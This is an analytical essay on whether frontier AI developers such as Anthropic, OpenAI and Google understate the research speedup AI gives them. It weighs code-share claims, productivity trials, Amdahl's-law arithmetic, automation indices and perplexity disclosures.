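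In September, when the six months were up, Amodei put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%" and complained that people had judged his forecast false because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The next month, in a conversation with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model now wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News articles reported the 90% figure.

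*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that Amodei's forecast had probably failed. To be generous to Amodei, the writer treated the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone and counted extra code that people would not otherwise have had time to write. He left out code that AI produces in bulk as training material and, probably, one-off code that nobody merges. He put AI's share of merged lines across the company at "more like 50%", though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. Counting every script that was at all useful would bring the company-wide figure closer to 90% than to 50%, but he thought few people would understand Amodei's claim that way.

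The 50% is an informed estimate based on public remarks by Amodei and others and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which nobody else can check. Anthropic had published no company-wide figure that could confirm or refute it. The 2026 essay is compatible with it, since a share that rose from low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026 could easily have passed 50% in autumn 2025. Google's figure for that autumn was also 50%, though the two companies may not have been counting the same thing.

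Amodei was wrong mainly about timing. Redwood Research guessed that AI would write 90% of code, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after his forecast, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" came in the fourteenth month and leaves out some of Claude's code, so the true share may have been near 90% by then. If it was, the forecast came true at most eight months late. The forecast did worse if Amodei meant programming everywhere, as he seemed to.

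His later statements matter more for the understatement hypothesis than the forecast does. He endorsed the higher figure, qualified it only when Benioff pressed him, and didn't clearly retract it. He could have said "about half of merged code, and more if you count scripts", which would have been accurate by Redwood Research's estimate and still impressive. Redwood Research also describes as false an Anthropic employee's claim at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Anyone who read the whole exchange with Benioff could have worked out roughly what was true, but the shorter, more exaggerated version spread more widely.

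Redwood Research advises against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, particularly when he has a reason to mislead, but it believes specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more safeguards there prevent falsehoods. The same distinction applies to the other companies. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the share of code written by AI in a system card or similar document and to explain how it was counted. The 2026 footnote meets part of this request by defining the measure, but it appears in a policy essay and doesn't include the data.

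### Which way the published shares lean

AI developers mostly have an incentive to publish a high share of AI-written code. Google used its figures to defend its spending to investors and to sell coding tools. Amodei had a forecast to defend and, according to Redwood Research, an incentive to make AI progress look faster than it was. Anthropic has a reason to choose a large figure even when it addresses policymakers. Its essay argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and that argument is more persuasive if AI already does most of the company's coding.

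The known errors in statements by the companies' own people are in the same direction, but there are only a few, all from Anthropic. Nobody outside Google has made a comparable check of its series, so we can't conclude that the 75% is inflated. The fair criticism is that Google gave customers the number without defining it, and the loosest plausible definition would produce a much higher share than the strictest.

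Some counting rules lower the share instead. Anthropic's rule leaves out Claude's work when the system fails to recognise it, and the total includes lines that neither a person nor Claude wrote. In the invented example, correcting both problems raised the share by 16 points. Code shares also leave out work that AI does without writing code. For example, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for defects before they merge, and the 80% doesn't include that work.

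These disagreements about counting matter less as the share rises. Redwood Research estimated that strict and loose counts at Anthropic differed by up to 40 percentage points in October 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's own strict and loose figures were more than 80% and 90% or more, about ten points apart. At 95%, the choice of rule would hardly matter. The figure would also be of little use for tracking monthly changes, which is a reasonable ground for Pichai's decision to drop it, whatever other motives he had.

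The broad form of the hypothesis fits this record badly. A company that wanted to hide how much work AI was doing would choose the strictest counting rule it could defend and not mention the looser one. Anthropic chose a strict rule for its main figure, but it also published its leaders' higher estimate in a footnote and told readers that the main figure was conservative. Amodei claimed more than the evidence supported. The row of the payoff table in which investors matter more than regulators fits this behaviour best, although the ordinary wish to defend his own forecast could also explain Amodei's remarks.

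The narrow form is hardly affected, because it leaves a company free to exaggerate its code share.

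## How much research speedup AI-written code implies

If having AI write 80% of a company's code normally brought a research speedup well above 2x, a company that reported that code share and a lower speedup would appear to be understating the speedup. The 2x level matters because one threshold in the companies' safety frameworks is a doubling of the pace of progress. Arithmetic can show which speedups are possible at a given code share. Trials and field studies of programmers show what happened in other workplaces, but none of them covered research at a frontier AI company.

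### When AI speeds up only the coding

By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 30% of a project's elapsed time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of its old time, which is a speedup of 1.37. Even instant coding would raise the speedup only to 1 / 0.7, or 1.43.

| Coding's share of elapsed time before AI | AI makes coding 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
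| 10% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

Faster coding therefore can't speed up a project more than 2x unless coding used to take more than half of the elapsed time. That seems unlikely for much of AI research, which also involves choosing ideas, running experiments across many machines, watching for failures and analysing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would replace the guesses in the table's first column with data.

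The share of code that AI writes also limits the speedup. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly and researchers type the other 20% as slowly as before, coding goes five times faster. If coding used to take 30% of the project, the research then goes 1.32 times as fast. Time spent checking AI's code would reduce that speedup. The limit holds only if the project needs as much code as before, and Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer shows that the amount of code can grow a lot.

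### When the supply of computing power is fixed

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of steps, but a research team can also use the time it saves to run more projects at once, in which case it is limited by the computing power available for experiments. A common economic formula makes progress proportional to labour raised to the power a, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 1 − a. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own labour. With computing power fixed, a gain of that size multiplies progress by 1.74 if a is 0.4, by 2 if a is 0.5 and by 2.30 if a is 0.6. Two companies with identical staff and tools could honestly report speedups on opposite sides of 2x because their analysts chose different values of a.

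The closest thing to a published estimate of *a* comes from company spending. A company that minimises its costs keeps hiring until another dollar spent on researchers adds as much as another dollar spent on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If *a* is one third, a fourfold labour gain produces a 1.59x speedup, and a 2x speedup would take an eightfold gain.

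One third is a weak estimate. It comes from 2024, before companies spent much on running AI agents as researchers, and the paper found no data on that spending. If managers misjudge which input is worth more, the shares reflect only their beliefs. The exponent could also be lower, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, which means that labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree. At higher values, a team can make up for scarce chips with more thinking, for example by planning experiments more carefully, while at lower values extra thinking soon stops helping because there are too few experiments to work on. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. The table gives the speedup from a fourfold labour gain, with computing power fixed.

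| Elasticity of substitution | Labour's weight 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 2.56 |

The speedup reaches 2x only where labour's weight is at least 0.5 and the elasticity is at least 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive, so nobody can say with confidence which row applies to a frontier company.

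Progress in AI also comes from training models with more computing power, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. The paper cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of given ability needs less computing power to train, has tripled each year. If a model's ability depends on the product of the two, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. To double overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to be about 3.4 times as fast. A more recent estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, in which case doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. A published speedup is therefore hard to interpret unless the company specifies which kind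 of progress it means.

### What developers gained in trials, and what they believed

The fourfold labour gain in these calculations is the staff's own estimate, and a well-known trial gives reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in mature software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

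The measured slowdown is out of date because the models are more than a year old. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what participants believed and what was measured matters more, because a company that polls its staff learns only what they believe.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Even the largest time saving in those intervals, 38%, is a speedup of 1.6 on coding tasks alone.

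METR doesn't consider these results a reliable measure of current productivity, and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration" but that the method had become unreliable.

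The data on submitted tasks give a limited check on how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Gains were larger where developers expected them, as METR's explanation implies. But none of these estimates is close to 2x, so a 2x average would require much larger gains on the tasks developers withheld.

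A survey can cover work that people refuse to do without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians on three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher, because people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. Its example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, although the dashboard matters little to the project.

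Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

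METR suspects that the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff is closer to a measure of speed than of value. If their speed and value differ by the same ratio as in the survey, a fourfold gain in speed becomes a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value. Raising that to the powers 0.4 to 0.6 gives a research speedup of about 1.3x to 1.8x. The ratio comes from a different group of people and may not apply to Anthropic's staff. Still, an honest poll that reports a fourfold gain can imply a research speedup below 2x.

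### A company where AI wrote most of the code changes

A mid-sized software company with good records provides a direct test of whether a high share of AI-written code can coexist with a modest productivity gain. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before it is merged.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels, which is a loose measure of code share because it counts whole changes rather than lines.

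Monthly pull requests per active developer grew by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Adopting the tools raised output by about 12%, and output kept rising as developers used them more. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels.

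That number could be too high or too low. Two statistical methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give average effects of 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate the effect, because they attribute a company-wide rise in early 2026 to time trends when AI may have caused it. On the other hand, developers chose when to adopt, and someone about to have a productive month may be more inclined to try a new tool, which would inflate the estimated effect.

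Review was the limiting factor. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company moved much of the work to automated reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, although this measure would miss damage to the codebase that builds up more slowly.

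He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, since the company they studied encouraged AI use and had no cap on AI spending. But 1.46 isn't an upper bound for a frontier AI company, where conditions are even more favourable. Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI use AI heavily and may get new models before anyone else, and in the study, output rose most among the heaviest users. It also rose by 44% in newer repositories, against a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Lines of code per developer went up about 2.2 times at the company studied, far less than at Anthropic. Output per developer doubled at the company studied, but if the main estimate is right, AI accounted for only part of that rise, even though it wrote the great majority of the changes.

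In October 2026, Google reported 30% more code submissions after four weeks of Argon, but its engineers already relied on earlier models, so the figure only compares Argon with those models. The total uplift over working without AI must be larger, unless the earlier models were slowing engineers down, but we can't tell from the 30% how much larger.

### From lines of code to finished software

Merged changes are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured gains at each stage up to the finished release, using data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with people who weren't recorded as using AI at the time would have been unreliable, because some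 of those people probably used it privately. The table gives output after adopting all the tools, as a multiple of output without them.

| What they counted | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code rose by more than 1,600%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which people must still test, review and package what AI produces. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months.

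The last row needs a caveat. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the study has no release estimate for fully autonomous agents because they can't publish software directly. The 30% increase in releases therefore reflects only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Those tools alone raised commits by 140%, so the fairer comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a steep drop.

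Research code may lose less of the gain between writing and use. A scientist who writes a script to test an idea can run it the same afternoon, without packaging it for customers or waiting for downloads. But the script may have to wait for chips, a constraint that most of the GitHub developers didn't face. The study also leaves out software that companies use only internally, which includes most of what an AI developer writes for its own research. Its warning about measurement still applies to Anthropic's eightfold figure, which is for merged code, near the top of the table. The gain could shrink as much between merged code and a better model as it did between lines of code and releases.

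### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Better models may also speed up the research that produces their successors, an effect that static studies of programmers can't measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. It measures model ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI.

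Under the paper's condition, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research inputs. The paper sets it at 1 because estimates suggest that both roughly triple each year. The second is how much algorithmic efficiency raises the index. The paper uses 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The third is the extra research effort that each additional point brings, which has to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, for the product to be above 1.

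To estimate how much companies have gained per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers little or no uplift when 3.7 Sonnet was released. If the uplift is now fourfold, each point added about 9%, which is below the requirement. According to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

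This result is sensitive to the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the same formula, a return of 1.2 lowers the requirement to 13%, and a return of 1.9 lowers it to 8%. A true fourfold gain in research effort would just meet the 8% requirement. But the fourfold figure describes staff labour. With an exponent of 0.5, it becomes a twofold gain in research effort, or about 4% per point, which is below the requirement in every case.

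This isn't evidence that the speedup is below 2x, because a company whose research went exactly twice as fast would also have gained about 4% per point over those 16 points. A company could pass 2x well before its progress became self-sustaining, so the absence of a runaway loop doesn't rule out that it is understating its speedup.

### What would raise the speedup

None of these studies implies that a company where AI writes 80% or 90% of the code must have a speedup above 2x. A low published figure is therefore not evidence of understatement by itself, and the third explanation remains plausible. The low figure becomes harder to believe as AI takes on more than coding. Suppose coding took 30% of a project and now goes ten times as fast, which gives an overall speedup of 1.37x. If agents also launch, monitor and analyse experiments, and make another 30% of the project five times as fast,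 the project takes 49% of its original time. The speedup rises to 2.04x, although the share of code written by AI may not have changed.

AI can also get more experiments out of the same chips. If agents optimise the software so that each chip runs 1.5 times as many experiments, a fourfold labour gain at an exponent of 0.4 produces a speedup of 2.22 instead of 1.74. AI that predicts which ideas will work would have a similar effect, because researchers would waste fewer experiments. Some of these improvements have a limit, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a low-level program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can be made at most twice as efficient.

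Surveys that ask about speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI when people take on low-value tasks, but, as METR points out, they can also miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible. A project that no team would have attempted by hand has no earlier completion time to compare with, so if such projects led to better models, an estimate based on time saved on old tasks would be too low.

Full automation would make the dispute over substitution much more important. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier company's computing power could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If that is a thousandfold gain in labour, labour has a weight of 0.5, and computing power for experiments is fixed, research would go about 32 times as fast at an elasticity of substitution of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5,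 it would go about twice as fast, and adding more AI researchers could not push it past that. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on this bottleneck as mixed, because nobody has settled whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Those runs can take three months or more, though companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model.

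## What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on who designs, runs and analyses experiments, though each chose its own measure. These figures are riskier to publish than the share of code that AI writes, because governments that worry about recursive self-improvement have more reason to care who runs the experiments than who writes the code.

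### OpenAI's automated research intern

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned intern as "autonomous" and able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's September definition is easier to meet, since it allows human direction and requires only some of the tasks to be that long. If "autonomous" was OpenAI's word and not Heaven's, the company relaxed its standard before announcing that it had met it.

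Much of the evidence in the September report is about how heavily researchers use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher by agent use made modest use of them. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Spending is a poor guide to results, because an agent that fails and tries again costs more than one that succeeds the first time.

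The ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday has the same limitation. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent runtime as one workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human labour, so the ratio more than tripled in under three months, but OpenAI doesn't claim that its research went three times as fast over the summer.

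OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI list that runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. In January the agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and the company highlights technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

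That share is likely to be low even if the agents contribute a lot to planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. A recommendation to abandon a project takes a few sentences, while the code for one experiment may run to thousands of lines.

Some of the most informative evidence is anecdotal. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't think they moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents seem to have shortened the time researchers spend waiting for a colleague's help, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure.

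Agents still needed a lot of supervision. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A task of that length takes a person a day at most, but the definition of the intern mentions tasks of a few days. This is compatible with the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, and real interns need help too. Before the deadline, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. But he was answering a journalist's question at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting.

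Fortune (2026) called the report unusually granular. OpenAI could have announced success without including the intervention rate or the warning about overall progress. Including them makes the report look less like an advertisement, but they would also suit a company that wanted its speedup to look small, as would Favaro and Clark's caveats.

### How long a task the agents can handle

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of task success as showing that the length of real research tasks its agents can handle stayed flat. This length is usually measured by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If Naam is right, a modest research speedup is plausible and a company has less to hide.

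OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July across several groups of tasks, sorted by length. Success rates can rise this way while the time horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, barely changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents' success rate rises from 65% to 85% on one-hour tasks but only from 50% to 51% on three-hour tasks. The time horizon would still be about three hours.

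The trend may understate progress, because researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve. A three-hour task in July may be more difficult than one in January. But the success rates may be too high, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with a clear outcome may be easier, since an agent can check its work against a clear test.

OpenAI's November figures support Naam's broader argument that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If success falls with length, their time horizon for unaided research was probably no more than about three hours. On its own test tasks, METR had earlier measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models in November, so older technology doesn't explain the gap.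 Real tasks come with vague instructions and unfamiliar internal systems, and the person who set the task may judge the result more strictly than an automatic test would.

By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two to three days.

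The two companies' rates aren't comparable because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem can be short. Anthropic also used Claude as the judge. Naam's reading may therefore be right about OpenAI but not about the industry, and neither company has published data that would let an outsider compare their rates.

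### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's report, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers the share of Anthropic's overall research and development that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of computing power. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, says that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote it and Jack Clark directed the research.

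A prototype called the R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of the work. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task.

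According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic had Claude models use internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate how far AI had automated the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Both the choice of records and the weighting of tasks can change such a share. Messages and documents probably capture more of the work that people discussed than of the work they did alone. To see the effect of weighting, suppose a team completes 100 tasks in a month: 60 would take a person one hour each, 30 would take eight hours and 10 would take eighty. Claude leads 20 of the short tasks, five of the medium ones and one of the long ones. It has led 26% of the tasks, but only 13% of the work when tasks are weighted by hours (140 of 1,100).

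Estimating the research speedup requires the share of elapsed time. Even if the 26% could be read as that share, the speedup would depend on how much faster the work goes at each level of Claude's involvement. The table applies Amdahl's law, assuming that Claude leads 26% of the work, collaborates on 64% and doesn't speed up the other 10%.

| Pace of the work on which Claude collaborates | Speedup if the work Claude leads goes 5 times faster | Speedup if the work Claude leads is instant |
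|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 1.3 times faster | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| 2 times faster | 2.12 | 2.38 |
| 3 times faster | 2.74 | 3.19 |

The index is compatible with a speedup above or below 2x. The headline figure of 26% matters less than the pace of the collaborative work, which makes up a much larger share. If 90% of the work had been collaborative in February and had gone twice as fast as without AI, the speedup then would have been 1.82x. Moving 26 points of that work to AL4, at five times the speed without AI, would have raised the speedup to 2.12x, an increase of about a sixth.

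A commenter on a Redwood Research post objects that AI changes which work a company takes on. The objection applies to the index as much as to code shares, because the share at AL4 can rise even if work on the next model is no further along.

At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. The zero at this level needs careful reading too, because a company whose rules require a person to approve each deployment would report 0% however little that person contributed. Under the narrow form of the understatement hypothesis, we would expect a company to be conservative about reporting AL5 work, since it would be the clearest sign of recursive self-improvement. The index doesn't separate AL4 work in which the supervisor corrected Claude several times from work that the supervisor approved without corrections.

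Using Claude as the judge adds uncertainty, though the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A Claude model might give too much credit to work by Claude, or it might credit people with ideas that an earlier Claude session suggested to them. Park says an outside check of the index would need a common method and a test of the judge, either by a third party or with another company's model. Anthropic has said it will bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff, and have them monitor measures like these.

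The publication is some evidence against the narrow form, if "scrutiny" includes press and political attention. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. A company trying to avoid that impression wouldn't publish a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, especially when no law required it. But Amodei had published an essay five days earlier calling for the industry to slow down, so Anthropic had an incentive to publish evidence that AI was taking over research, which made his case more urgent. Anthropic was then arguing for the kind of intervention that the understatement hypothesis assumes it fears.

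### Tests of Claude on research tasks

Anthropic's policy essay describes two tests of skills that are closer to research judgement than routine coding is, and a demonstration of Claude running a project. None of the three measures how fast the company's research goes.

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a real training speedup. If the company's own training code is already well tuned, Claude can't make it anything like 52 times as fast. The test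 still shows a large improvement between models on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Anthropic tested Claude agents on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored attempts by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Agents are well suited to problems with a reliable score because they can try many ideas quickly. Much of frontier research has no such score until a company has paid for a large experiment.

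Anthropic's next-step test of judgement used 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

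With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The larger problem is that Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so another researcher seeing those moments for the first time would probably also have beaten many of the choices. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. To check whether the judge favoured models, it ran the test on 127 other moments when the researcher's move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

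At win rates of 64% on wrong turns and 20% on strong moves, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were wrong turns, which is unlikely for skilled staff. The 20% may understate the models' judgement, because the judge knew that the researcher's move had worked and could only guess how the alternative would have turned out. Either way, these results fit OpenAI's finding that people still do most of the planning, and they don't suggest that Anthropic is hiding a model with better research judgement than its staff.

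### OpenAI's figures on pretraining

OpenAI later published a measure of progress itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, with lower scores being better. Developers track it during pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text before being trained for particular uses. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8.

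Pachocki wrote that this disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. A company that also feared political consequences would have had a second reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. His remark and other reactions are in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi.

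The blogger points out that the measure covers only pretraining. By this measure, OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although its models improved greatly through later stages of training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced part of the curve's shape.

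Perplexity also can't show how much of the progress AI caused, so OpenAI could report it openly and still understate AI's contribution. It would suit the source-neutral thresholds that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes, but regulators who adopted it as their main measure would miss any acceleration in the later stages of training.

### What is still missing

OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" and Anthropic says that AI makes research move "much faster", but neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's essay and index post gives a figure for the speedup. Safety documents do give figures, as does an outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the review's central estimate is that capabilities were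 advancing at about twice their earlier pace.

An outsider can't calculate the speedup from the published figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, five of which would help most with calculating the speedup or judging how much control people retain. The companies' posts include only figures loosely related to those five. The paper also rates each metric's sensitivity, meaning how much a company might lose by publishing it.

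| Proposed metric | What it would add | Sensitivity | Nearest figure in the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, AI, and both together | Uplift that doesn't rest on opinion | Low to moderate | Anthropic's comparison on one safety problem |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | The pace of algorithmic progress | Low to moderate | OpenAI's perplexity by model |
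| How researchers divide their time | How much of the work AI could speed up | Low to moderate | OpenAI's breakdown of agents' output |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How close AI is to directing research | High | OpenAI's statement that people still decide |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people now do the same work | Moderate to high | None |

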